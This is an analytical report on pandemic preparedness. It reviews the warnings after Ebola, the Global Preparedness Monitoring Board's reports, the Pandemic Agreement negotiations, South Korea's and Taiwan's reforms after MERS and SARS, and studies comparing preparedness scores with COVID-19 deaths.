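The demands also suited Ebola better than COVID-19. The epidemic had struck three of the world's poorest countries, so the reviewers focused on building capacity in places that lacked it. Rich countries appeared mainly as donors, and their governments had little reason to see the reviews as a warning about their own hospitals.

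The advice on travel is harder to judge. The reviewers agreed that governments and airlines had imposed restrictions without good scientific grounds, and that these had kept aid from the affected countries and would make the next government slower to report an outbreak. Screening travellers can work for Ebola because patients are infectious only once they are ill, but COVID-19 also spread from people who felt well, and countries such as New Zealand kept it out largely by closing their borders. Yet the WHO advised against travel restrictions when it declared the COVID-19 emergency. The reviewers were still right that restrictions discourage reporting. After scientists in southern Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries banned flights from the region within days.

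### Disease X

After Ebola, the WHO began listing the diseases that most urgently needed research because they could cause an epidemic and had few or no treatments or vaccines. In February 2018 it added "Disease X", meaning a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people. The other entries were named diseases, including Ebola, Lassa fever, Nipah, Zika, and SARS and MERS, which shared an entry. Influenza was not on the list because it had its own programmes.

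The Disease X entry was meant to encourage laboratories to develop methods that work for many viruses, since they cannot develop a vaccine against an unknown one. Some scientists called COVID-19 the first Disease X. The label is accurate in that nobody had seen the virus before, but it was a close relative of the SARS virus, and coronaviruses were already on the list by name.

The named entries probably helped more. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) chose MERS as one of its first three targets and supported the University of Oxford's work on a vaccine. In 2020 the Oxford team used the same carrier virus for its COVID-19 vaccine.

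### *A World at Risk*

In May 2018 the WHO and the World Bank created the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) to carry on the work of the UN task force. The board came closer than any earlier body to being the independent monitor the Ebola reviewers wanted. It could assess and advise, but it had no power over governments.

The Board's 15 members were well placed to be heard. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former Norwegian prime minister who had led the WHO during SARS, chaired it with Elhadj As Sy of the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation. Members included Anthony Fauci, head of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, and George Gao, director of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention. The health ministers of Russia and Rwanda, the head of UNICEF and the Indian government's principal scientific adviser also served. Two other members, Victor Dzau and Ilona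 Kickbusch, had written the 2017 assessment with Moon.

In the foreword to *A World at Risk* (2019), the GPMB's first annual report, Brundtland and As Sy warned of "a very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. They added that "the world is not prepared."

The death toll is a calculation about 1918, not a forecast. GPMB put the deaths in that pandemic at up to 50 million, or 2.8% of the people then alive. The same share of the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would be

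0.028 × 7.7 billion ≈ 216 million.

The Board's range is much lower and matches that of a 2006 Lancet paper by Christopher Murray and colleagues, which the Board cites. They applied the death rates of 1918–20 to the 2004 population, adjusted for lower death rates in richer places, and estimated 51 to 81 million deaths. Like the American threat assessments, the Board's report included no probability.

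The excess deaths from COVID-19 were between a quarter and a half of the Board's figure. Its economic estimate, which came from the World Bank, was too low. The Bank expected a pandemic like that of 1918 to cost $3 trillion, or up to 4.8% of world output, and a moderate one to cost 2.2%. The Board took these numbers from a 2014 article on the website of CNBC, the business news channel. Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026) puts the loss from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion. The two sums may cover different periods, but COVID-19 evidently did more economic damage than the World Bank had expected from a deadlier pandemic.

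The Board described the threat more broadly than British planners had. It warned of any lethal respiratory pathogen, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, and noted that scientists had made very little progress on vaccines and drugs for respiratory diseases other than influenza. It also found that only a third of countries had the core capacities the regulations required. This finding relied on governments' own reports for 2018, in which 117 of 182 placed themselves in the lower levels of the scale. Because governments were rating themselves, the true position may have been worse. None of the 59 countries that had written a national action plan after an assessment had fully funded it.

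### Seven actions and a deadline

The Board named who should act and set targets for September 2020, one year after publication. The table gives an example for each action.

| Who should act | What the Board asked for | A target for September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of government | Meet their duties under the regulations and fund preparedness every year | Every country that has assessed its capacities has a costed plan and has started on it |
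| G7, G20, G77 and regional bodies | Keep their promises and review progress at yearly meetings | They monitor their own commitments |
| All countries | Appoint a senior national coordinator and hold regular exercises | The 59 countries with action plans have a coordinator |
| Countries, donors and international agencies | Prepare for a fast-spreading, lethal respiratory disease | Timetables for a universal influenza vaccine and broad-spectrum antivirals |
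| The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank | Include pandemics in their assessments of economic risk | Regular country reviews cover preparedness |
| Aid donors | Give more to the poorest countries and the WHO | WHO members agree to pay more; the contingency fund receives $100 million a year |
| The United Nations | Settle who leads in a health emergency | Two exercises across the UN system, one of them on a deliberate release |

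These demands were more specific than the American threat assessments, and outsiders could check whether anyone had met them. But most of the targets were for plans, timetables and appointments. The Board mentioned school closures and supply chains but set no targets for masks, tests or contact tracers. For a respiratory pandemic, it concentrated on vaccines, drugs and research, as American officials had in 2005. A government that met every target on time would have had better plans in September 2020 and perhaps a quicker chain of command, but not much more of the equipment and staff it had lacked that spring.

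Governments and donors could also have questioned the Board's independence, since the WHO hosted its secretariat and the Board asked them to give the WHO more money. But the Board's complaint about funding was accurate, because the response to an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had used up the WHO's contingency fund in 2019.

### Fifteen weeks

The Board published its report on 18 September 2019. Fifteen weeks later, on 31 December, WHO staff in China picked up a notice from the Wuhan health authorities about cases of pneumonia. Fifteen weeks was too little time to carry out the seven actions, so it is fairer to judge preparedness against the older advice, much of which the Ebola reviewers had given three or four years earlier.

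In January the regulations worked in part. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received a reply on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. About a week later, Chinese scientists put the virus's genetic sequence in a public database, so vaccine work could begin at once. On 22 and 23 January the WHO's emergency committee could not agree on whether to recommend declaring an international emergency, and members asked for an intermediate level of alert, which both the Ebola reviewers and the GPMB had proposed.

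The WHO declared the emergency on 30 January. Many governments then did little until March, so few of them would probably have acted on a milder warning a week earlier.

The Board correctly warned that the World Bank's pandemic insurance scheme, meant to send poor countries money early in an outbreak, had overly strict conditions for payment. These included a twelve-week wait, and the scheme did not release its $196 million for COVID-19 until April 2020. The bank later closed the scheme. The WHO's members missed the Board's deadline for raising their dues, but in 2022 they agreed to raise them in stages until they cover half of the core budget.

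### The 2021 panel and the Pandemic Fund

In May 2020 the WHO's members asked for another review. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, published its main report a year later. The panel called February 2020 a lost month. It also counted at least 11 earlier panels and commissions since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and governments had never carried out most of those groups' recommendations.

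Sirleaf and Clark's panel wanted a council of heads of state to keep attention on pandemic preparedness, a new treaty within six months, a facility that could raise $5 billion to $10 billion a year for preparedness, and power for the WHO to investigate outbreaks without waiting for permission. Governments did not create the council or grant the WHO that power, and the treaty took four years.

The financing facility became the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022. It gives poorer countries grants for laboratories, surveillance and health workers, and awarded the first $338 million in July 2023. By then donors had promised it about $2 billion, which was an improvement on the one-off pledges of 2015 but far less than the panel wanted.

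### A treaty that nobody can sign yet

WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty, on 20 May 2025. They could agree only by postponing its most disputed part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing. The annex would set the terms on which countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and what they receive in return. In 2016, the WHO's committee had declined to address the same problem by extending the influenza framework.

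Both sides draw on their experience of COVID-19. According to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), a public radio report, richer countries want scientists everywhere to have quick, easy access to data, as they did in January 2020. Poorer countries remember that rich ones bought several times as much vaccine as they needed during the pandemic. They want guarantees that countries that share a virus will get the resulting products, and some propose a database open only to users who register and sign a contract with the WHO. Moon, who now co-directs a global health centre in Geneva, told KBIA that the agreement was in "continued limbo".

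The treaty's main text already contains part of the deal. According to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), published by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO rapid access to about 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices. But the annex has to define which manufacturers count as participants, and no country can sign or ratify the treaty until members adopt the annex.

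Negotiators missed their first deadline, May 2026, and WHO (2026) announced that they would need up to another year. In September they were still debating what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases should take part. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, was more hopeful than Moon. It reported that positions were converging and that a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Another two weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, but members recommitted to finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

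As things stand, the United States will not be part of the bargain. Besides leaving the WHO, it rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, which most other countries have accepted. American vaccine makers might still sign contracts with the WHO, but their government would not have promised to let the doses leave the country.

The amendments changed less than the reviewers had hoped. The reviewers had asked for a lower level of alarm that could be raised earlier, but the amendments created a "pandemic emergency", which is a higher level than the existing one. They also set up a committee of member states to encourage compliance, but it cannot impose penalties.

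### The Board's last report

The Board's latest assessment, *A World on the Edge* (May 2026), found that outbreaks were becoming more frequent and more damaging, and that countries were less able to recover from them. The accompanying release, *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), concluded that the world was no safer from pandemics after a decade of investment.

The best evidence for this concerns money and vaccines. Business Standard's *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO* reports the Board's finding that development aid for health has fallen to its 2009 level. In recent outbreaks, mpox vaccines took 24 to 27 months to reach poor countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines. The Board's evidence that outbreaks are more frequent is weaker. The WHO detected nearly twice as many health emergencies in 2024 as in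 2015, but some of the increase may reflect better detection, which the reviewers had asked for.

Governments do not dispute the general conclusion. In its draft declaration for a September 2026 meeting on pandemics, the United Nations (2026) described the world as "still insufficiently prepared".

The Board's mandate ends in 2026. According to Expansión's *El mundo no aprendió del COVID* (2026), the Board's final priorities are to conclude the Pandemic Agreement, secure money for preparedness and for the first day of an emergency, and establish a permanent, independent body to monitor pandemic risk. Moon and colleagues had called for a permanent monitor in January 2017.

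## South Korea and Taiwan: preparation after a real epidemic

South Korea and Taiwan changed their laws and institutions after deadly coronavirus outbreaks, SARS in Taiwan in 2003 and MERS in South Korea in 2015. These changes prepared them for COVID-19, and both kept deaths low in 2020. Many people have concluded that governments learn from epidemics what they do not learn from reports. *How the lessons of previous epidemics helped successful countries fight covid-19*, published in the BMJ, makes this argument for Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Liberia.

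### The Korean MERS outbreak of 2015

In May 2015 a 68-year-old man fell ill a week after returning to South Korea from the Middle East. He went to a clinic, spent three days in a hospital in Pyeongtaek, tried a second clinic and then went to Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, according to *Factors Influencing the Response to Infectious Diseases*. Staff there learned where he had travelled and asked for a MERS test, which confirmed the infection on 20 May. By then he had been in contact with 742 people, as Park, Lee and colleagues found in *The first case of the 2015 Korean Middle East Respiratory Syndrome outbreak* (2015).

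The virus spread mainly inside hospitals. Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, attributes 153 of the 186 cases to five patients, one of whom infected 85 people. Thirty-eight people died. Officials quarantined about 17,000 other people, but the health ministry refused for more than two weeks to name the affected hospitals, so the public did not know which ones were safe.

South Korea had some warning before MERS arrived in 2015. It recorded three SARS cases in 2003, and the government set up the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) the following year. Scientists had known about MERS since 2012. Yet most Korean doctors and the national health authority knew little about the virus at the time of the outbreak, according to *Public Health Network Structure and Collaboration Effectiveness during the 2015 MERS Outbreak*.

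KCDC also did all the testing itself for the first ten days. The private laboratories it then turned to had no approved kits and had to use research-only products that officials had found accurate enough. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025), written by three members of the agency's staff, compares this with what happened five years later.

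| | MERS, 2015 | COVID-19, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed case | 20 May | 20 January |
| Regional government laboratories start testing | 30 May (day 10) | Soon after 24 January (day 4) |
| First private laboratories start testing | 3 June (day 14) | 7 February (day 18) |
| Private institutions | 5, then 40 hospitals three days later | 47, then 31 more around 20 February |
| Kits they used | Research products | Kits that regulators had authorised |

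Private laboratories started testing longer after the first case in 2020 than in 2015. But in 2015 the hospital outbreaks were already near their peak when private testing began. Laboratories had not been able to keep up, so the number of tests kept rising while cases fell. In 2020 the private laboratories were ready eleven days before officials found the first large cluster. Some of that margin was luck, since officials could have found the cluster sooner.

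### The reforms that followed

The National Assembly set up a special committee in July 2015. It held nine hearings, questioned hospital directors and doctors, and asked the state auditors to investigate. In January 2016 the auditors called for disciplinary action against 16 people.

The government gave KCDC more authority and a 24-hour emergency operations centre with full-time epidemiologists. Pacheco Pardo, Avendano Pabon and colleagues note in *Preventing the Next Pandemic* (2020) that the reorganisation also drew on an earlier disaster, the 2014 sinking of the Sewol ferry, which killed 304 people.

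After the secrecy over hospitals, lawmakers amended the Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act to require the government to disclose information such as where infected people had been. Investigators in 2015 had relied heavily on what patients could remember. The amended act also let health officials obtain telephone location data, card payments and similar records without a court order.

The government introduced emergency use authorisation, which allows laboratories to use a new test kit before it gets normal approval. Regulators first used it in August 2016, for MERS and Zika kits. Park and colleagues report that it took about 60 days to authorise the Zika kits and bring in private laboratories. KCDC also formed a standing group with private laboratory specialists, so officials already knew the people they would need.

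Hospitals added negative-pressure rooms, which keep contaminated air from leaking into corridors, but this reform was the least complete. According to *COVID-19 in South Korea*, the specialist hospitals for infectious disease had still not been built, KCDC was still part of the health ministry, and many experts thought the preparations had not been enough.

### January to March 2020 in South Korea

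In December 2019 KCDC ran a tabletop exercise about a South Korean family who return from China with a mysterious pneumonia. British officials had rehearsed a similar problem in Exercise Alice. The Korean exercise was more useful because its participants had tests, laboratories and legal powers to work with, and needed them within weeks.

After the second COVID-19 case, on 24 January, KCDC passed its test method to regional laboratories, which together could then test up to 2,000 people a day. It invited manufacturers to submit kits on 28 January and published its own method the next day as a reference for them. KCDC and the Korean Society of Laboratory Medicine checked each kit against that method, and regulators authorised the first one on 4 February. Three days later, 47 medical institutions whose staff had completed training and passed a proficiency test began using the authorised kits.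 National capacity rose to about 20,000 tests a day. The work that had taken 60 days for Zika took ten days, partly because the Zika kits relied on the same technique.

The large cluster appeared on 18 February, when officials confirmed the country's 31st case, a member of the Shincheonji Church in the city of Daegu. Two days later they began testing about 9,000 of the church's members there. By 28 March South Korea had tested 369,530 people and found 9,645 cases, according to *Evaluation of Four Commercial Kits for SARS-CoV-2 Real-Time Reverse-Transcription Polymerase Chain Reaction*. That is about one case for every 38 people tested. New infections peaked at the end of February and fell to about 100 a day by mid-March, without a national lockdown.

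Investigators used the new powers to trace contacts, and local governments published patients' movements in enough detail that people could identify some patients. In March the National Human Rights Commission objected, and KCDC told local officials to publish less.

The isolation beds ran out, and in early March more than 2,000 patients in Daegu were waiting at home for one. A few died at home. The government then improvised centres for people with mild illness, some in the training facilities of companies such as Samsung and LG. Fifteen of these centres admitted more than 3,000 patients within three weeks, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*. Officials also had to ration masks from 9 March, even though mask sales had boomed after MERS.

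Park and colleagues describe their own agency's work, so they have reason to present it well, but other accounts confirm the main dates and numbers. They also credit South Korean companies' ability to make test kits, which did not result from MERS, and write that a country dependent on imports would have needed much longer.

### Taiwan after SARS

SARS hit Taiwan harder than anywhere except mainland China and Hong Kong. Published death tolls range from 37 to 181, probably because compilers defined SARS cases and deaths differently. In April 2003 the authorities sealed off Hoping Hospital in Taipei with more than a thousand patients, staff and visitors inside, and the virus kept spreading among them.

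Taiwan's disease-control law and its Centers for Disease Control both date from 1999, before SARS, according to *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19*. An enterovirus outbreak in 1998 may have contributed to their creation. After SARS the government strengthened the law and created a National Health Command Center, from which officials direct central and local authorities in a large outbreak. It also stockpiled protective equipment, designated a network of hospitals and made an inventory of isolation rooms. From 2004 every airport had infrared equipment to detect passengers with a fever.

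Officials keep the system in use between emergencies by running a mass influenza vaccination campaign each year. Pacheco Pardo and colleagues regard the campaign as a functional exercise because it keeps officials and private providers working together. Some officials in 2020 also had epidemic experience, including Taiwan's vice-president, Chen Chien-jen, an epidemiologist who had been health minister during SARS.

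Taiwan is not a member of the WHO and could not rely on it for information. Taiwanese officials began to act on 31 December 2019, the day of the first public notice from Wuhan. The table lists their main steps.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 31 December | Officials form a task force and check passengers aboard flights from Wuhan |
| 5 January | Doctors begin testing recent travellers from Wuhan with fever or respiratory symptoms for 26 viruses, including SARS and MERS |
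| 15 January | The government lists the new disease in the same legal category as MERS and Ebola |
| 20 January | The government activates the Central Epidemic Command Center, which coordinates ministries and briefs the press daily |
| 21 January | Officials confirm the first case, a traveller from Wuhan |
| 7 February | The government bars foreigners who have recently been in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao; returning residents must quarantine at home for 14 days |

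*Changes in Sex Life among People in Taiwan during the COVID-19 Pandemic* counts at least 124 actions by Taiwan's government between 20 January and 24 February. Doctors could see patients' recent travel through the national health insurance database, and officials monitored people in quarantine electronically. In *How Taiwan prevented the outbreak of COVID-19*, Hwang, Lin and colleagues (2020) report 440 cases and seven deaths by 6 June, in a population of about 24 million. There had been no local infection since April.

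### What an epidemic gives a government that a report does not

The Korean testing programme is the best evidence for the claim that governments learn things from an epidemic that they do not learn from warnings. In 2015 private laboratories lacked approved kits. Officials then created a procedure to authorise kits, practised it in 2016 and used it in 2020. None of the British or German warnings led so clearly to a remedy that was later used.

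The most obvious difference between an exercise and a real epidemic is political blame. No British minister lost a job over officials' failure to finish implementing the lessons of Exercise Cygnus, since no one had died in the exercise. In South Korea, blame for deaths from MERS added urgency to reforms that had been easy to postpone. Lawmakers questioned officials and doctors about the deaths, and the president replaced her health minister in August 2015.

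An outbreak also trains staff and exposes weaknesses that a manual cannot, such as which laboratories will fall behind. Hundreds of Korean and Taiwanese officials had already traced contacts, run quarantines and argued with hospitals about beds. Jung Eun-kyeong, who led KCDC in 2020, had worked on its MERS response. Pacheco Pardo and colleagues stress that such people worked in permanent expert agencies, which kept their knowledge in use when governments changed.

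Legal powers depend less on experience. Taiwan had its basic law before SARS, and an exercise led British officials to draft the bill that became the Coronavirus Act. But South Korea's more intrusive powers, such as access to phone location data, would have been much harder to pass before the public had seen an outbreak spread through hospitals.

Public acceptance may be the hardest thing to create in advance. In a 2020 poll, South Koreans reported following health advice more closely than they had during MERS. Mask sales grew from 0.67 trillion won in 2015 to an estimated 1.8 trillion in 2020, although South Koreans also wear masks against air pollution, and COVID-19 increased the 2020 figure.

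### Canada, mainland China and Hong Kong

Canada's experience with SARS was not enough to make it one of the best-prepared countries for COVID-19. SARS killed 44 people there, nearly all in or around Toronto. Ontario held a public inquiry led by a judge, Archie Campbell, and the federal government created a national public health agency in 2004. David Naylor, who had led the federal review of SARS, still thought the country's COVID-19 response had benefited greatly from the experience.

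Some of Canada's results after SARS were poor. Ontario bought about 55 million N95 respirators after the outbreak and let them expire. Campbell had recommended protecting health workers without waiting for scientific certainty about how a disease spreads, but in 2020 nurses' unions were again in dispute with the authorities over access to respirators. About four fifths of Canada's deaths in the first wave were among care home residents. SARS had spread mainly in hospitals, and officials had learned more about protecting hospitals than care homes.

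Mainland China had more SARS deaths than anywhere else. Its government rewrote the emergency laws afterwards and set up procedures for local officials to report outbreaks, but officials in Wuhan did not pass on what doctors had told them. Pacheco Pardo and colleagues argue that China had learned the lesson but failed to apply it, because local officials avoided reporting bad news to their superiors and feared for the local economy. If a country can learn a lesson without applying it, the claim that countries learn from epidemics is almost impossible to disprove, since a defender can explain any failure that way.

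Hong Kong had more mixed results. SARS killed 299 people there, and the government set up a Centre for Health Protection in 2004. In the first two years of COVID-19, the city recorded just over 200 deaths. The Omicron wave then killed about 9,000 people between February and May 2022, and for a time the city's death rate was among the highest in the world. Most people over 80 were unvaccinated when the wave began, although vaccines had been available for about a year.

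Hong Kong had learned from SARS to isolate patients, trace contacts and wear masks. These measures worked so well against COVID-19 at first that many older people saw little reason to accept a vaccine. Even so, by early 2023 Hong Kong had recorded about 13,000 deaths among its 7.4 million people, or roughly 1,800 per million, compared with about 3,400 per million in the United Kingdom by that June. The two governments counted deaths differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the early success still saved lives.

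South Korea's emergency authorisation had a similar gap. Kim points out that it covered only medical devices such as test kits, because slow diagnosis had been the problem in 2015. The United States had created its version in response to the anthrax attacks of 2001, to get drugs and vaccines to people quickly. Both countries authorised their first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, but only South Korea had built a system around mass testing. The United States began vaccinating that December, and South Korea more than two months later. The law was probably not the main reason for South Korea's later start, since its government had also been slow to order vaccines while cases were few.

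### New Zealand, Australia and the rival explanations

New Zealand and Australia had a few imported SARS cases but no deaths and no epidemic. Chang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries*, give 25 COVID-19 deaths in New Zealand and 909 in Australia by the end of 2020. On their population figures, this is

25 ÷ 4.8 million ≈ 5 per million

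and

909 ÷ 24.5 million ≈ 37 per million.

South Korea had about 900 deaths by then, or 17 per million. Japan also had low mortality in the first wave, although it had not had a SARS or MERS outbreak. Pacheco Pardo and colleagues trace Japan's preparations to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but that pandemic also reached Britain and the United States.

Island geography alone does not explain why these countries did well. New Zealand, Australia, Taiwan and Japan are islands, and South Korea is effectively one because its only land border is closed, but Britain is also an island and did worse. The sea helps only if a government controls arrivals. New Zealand and Australia closed their borders to most foreigners in March 2020, and Taiwan did so in stages from February. South Korea barred travellers from the province around Wuhan but not from the rest of China, so border closure cannot explain its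 success.

New Zealand's influenza plan also included containment, which British planners rejected. Its "Keep It Out" and "Stamp It Out" stages covered border measures and the control of early clusters. A country could therefore plan for containment without having had an epidemic of its own. But New Zealand had too few contact tracers in March 2020 and relied on one of the world's strictest lockdowns to eliminate the virus. Its first case came more than a month after South Korea's, so ministers had time to watch what happened in China and Italy.

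Most of these measures require wealth and capable government, but Britain, Italy and the United States had both. Trust in government probably helped, as it seems to have in Norway. The effect of masks is hard to separate from the effect of experience with epidemics, since SARS was one reason people in Hong Kong and Taiwan wore them. People in Hong Kong were also still wearing masks when so many died there in 2022.

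New Zealand and Australia matched the low death tolls of countries that had been through an earlier epidemic, so such experience was not necessary for success. However, they relied more on lockdowns to do so. South Korea and Taiwan could use testing, tracing and quarantine earlier instead of ordering everyone to stay at home, and this is the advantage most clearly connected with their reforms.

### Cross-country studies of SARS exposure

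Ru, Yang and Zou (2020), in *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, tried to separate the effect of SARS from these other influences. They first compared Google searches in 178 countries and territories outside mainland China from 20 to 31 January 2020, when most had no COVID-19 cases, allowing for income, population, trade with China and local infections. On Google's scale of 0 to 100, interest in "coronavirus" was about 11 points higher in places that had recorded SARS cases than in those that had not. The average for the whole sample was 9.

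They then examined how quickly 142 governments imposed restrictions as cases rose. In countries without SARS deaths, each 2.7-fold rise in confirmed cases multiplied the chance that a government would close all its schools on a given day by about 1.8. For countries with SARS deaths, their estimates imply a multiplier of

1.83 × 2.09 ≈ 3.8.

They found similar patterns for closing workplaces, cancelling events and restricting travel.

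The study measures experience crudely. It classes South Korea as inexperienced because the country had no SARS deaths, and it does not count MERS. Britain and the United States, which had imported SARS cases, count as experienced on the looser measure. The study repeats the analysis without Asia to rule out the effect of being near China, but outside Asia only Canada, France and South Africa had SARS deaths. It also measures the strictest closures, whereas South Korea and Taiwan mostly relied on other tools.

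Ru and colleagues also report fewer cases per person, and fewer deaths per case, in countries that had SARS deaths. They only compared averages, using data up to May 2020, and did not account for age, geography or how much each country tested.

Tsuei (2020), in *How previous epidemics enable timelier COVID-19 responses*, defined experience more broadly, as having been through any major epidemic in the previous twenty years. The 37 of 178 health systems with such experience introduced their COVID-19 policies about 6 to 10 days earlier than the rest. If infections double every three days, as they did in parts of Europe in March 2020, an epidemic grows fourfold during a six-day delay and about tenfold during a ten-day delay.

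However, the result largely lost statistical significance when Tsuei also accounted for the size of the earlier epidemic and the years since it ended. Neither of these had a significant effect of its own. The three measures overlap, which makes their effects hard to separate, but the study does not support the idea that people learn more from a worse or more recent epidemic.

Chang and colleagues looked at deaths directly. Across 91 countries in 2020, those with more SARS cases in 2003 had fewer COVID-19 deaths, after allowing for 20 other characteristics and the number of tests. By their estimate, one standard deviation more SARS experience went with

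1 − e^(−0.332 × 1.481) ≈ 39%

fewer deaths a week. They acknowledge that this is a correlation. The sample includes mainland China, which had by far the most SARS cases and reported few COVID-19 deaths after its first wave, so one unusual country may account for part of the result. They also treated each week as a separate test, although the same countries appear every time and most of the relationships hardly changed from week to week. Their estimates are therefore less certain than the published statistics suggest.

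Together, these studies make it likely that governments with experience of epidemics acted sooner. They are much weaker evidence that this experience saved lives, because the places with many SARS cases were mostly in East Asia, where officials and the public differed from those in Europe in many other ways.

### Borrowing another country's experience

South Korea took the idea for its most useful reform from an American statute. On 1 July 2015, during the MERS outbreak, medical specialists at a meeting of the Korean Academy of Science and Technology urged the government to adopt emergency authorisation on the American model. Kim describes how officials then adapted a law meant for bioterrorism to test kits. The outbreak gave them the reason to act, but any government could have read the American statute.

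Other countries could also have borrowed from South Korea. In 2016, its health ministry published *Learning from MERS*, a long review of its own failures. British officials asked for a briefing paper on the Korean response that same year, but it was never finished.

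## Whether measured preparedness predicted COVID-19 deaths

The experiences of South Korea and Taiwan suggest that preparation saved lives, but two places are a small sample. Researchers have also compared preparedness scores with death rates across more countries. If high-scoring countries did no better than others, it is less clear what governments lost by ignoring the warnings.

### How the two main scores work

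On 24 October 2019, about two months before the first public notice from Wuhan, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* reports that researchers answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries, using public information from bodies such as the WHO and the World Bank. They grouped the answers into 34 indicators and six categories. Five categories cover preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, the health system and compliance with international norms. The sixth, "risk environment", covers political and social conditions that make a country more vulnerable.

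The United States ranked first in the Global Health Security Index, with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom ranked second, with 77.9. The average score was 40.2, and NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) concluded that no country was fully prepared. The United States' weakest category was risk environment, in which it ranked 19th.

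The other score comes from the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary inspection that the WHO introduced in 2016. Officials grade their own country first, and a team of outside experts then visits to check the grades. They use the WHO's *Joint External Evaluation Tool* (2018) to rate capacities in 19 areas, such as laboratories and surveillance, from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). The WHO designed the evaluation to show each government what to fix, not to rank countries.

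### Early comparisons with reported deaths

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness*, compared both scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 11 March and 1 July 2020. The correlation with deaths was 0.31 for the Index and 0.37 for the evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both figures are positive, so better-prepared countries tended to report more deaths. The relationship was weak, however. Squaring the first figure gives

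0.31² ≈ 0.10,

which means that the Index accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between countries.

The result also depended on the date chosen. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) compared Index scores with deaths per person in the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, when countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per person. The virus had struck well-connected western European countries first, while much of eastern Europe, where scores were lower, had its worst waves the following winter. Analyses that stopped in June 2020 therefore partly measured which countries the virus reached first.

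The United States had the highest score, 83.5, and that score attracted the most ridicule. The Index's makers replied in NTI's *Risky Business* that people had misread it, since their main finding was that every country had important gaps. This is a fair defence of the score, but it does not explain why countries with much lower scores had fewer deaths.

### Undercounted deaths and older populations

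Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) point out in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* that reported deaths depend on testing and on how consistently doctors record COVID-19 as a cause of death. Good laboratories and registries help a country count more of its COVID-19 deaths, and they also raise its preparedness score.

In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated that high-income countries reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, and sub-Saharan African countries about 9%. If a country in each group lost 1,000 people per million, the high-income country would report about 750 deaths per million and the African country about 90, so the high-income country's death rate would look about eight times as high.

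Age distorts the comparison in the same direction, because COVID-19 mostly killed old people and rich countries have older populations. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, concluded that preparedness appeared harmful largely because of simple methods, misclassified deaths, older populations and the virus's earlier arrival in rich countries.

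When Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both undercounting and age, the relationship reversed. A 10% higher preparedness score was associated with about 16% fewer deaths in the first 100 days of a country's outbreak and about 10% fewer in the first 300, though the 300-day estimate is also consistent with no effect.

### The 2022 Lancet analysis and the role of trust

Even with corrected data, measured preparedness was not always linked to deaths. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) covered 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It examined how many people caught the virus separately from the share of infected people who died, because a government might be good at preventing infections but bad at treating patients, or the reverse.

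The researchers first adjusted infection rates for factors such as season, altitude, income and population density, and fatality ratios for factors such as age, obesity and smoking. They then tested whether nearly thirty measures of preparedness, health care, government and society could explain the remaining differences. Neither the Global Health Security Index nor the Joint External Evaluation was meaningfully linked to infections or fatality, and neither were their separate components. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all had low adjusted rates of infection and death despite low preparedness scores.

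Trust predicted infection rates better than measured preparedness did. Countries where more people trusted the government, or agreed that "most people can be trusted", had fewer infections, though not a lower fatality ratio. Bollyky and colleagues calculated that there would have been 13% fewer infections worldwide if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40% fewer if every country had at least its level of trust in other people. Denmark's levels were higher than those in about three quarters of the countries measured. These estimates assume that trust caused the difference in infections.

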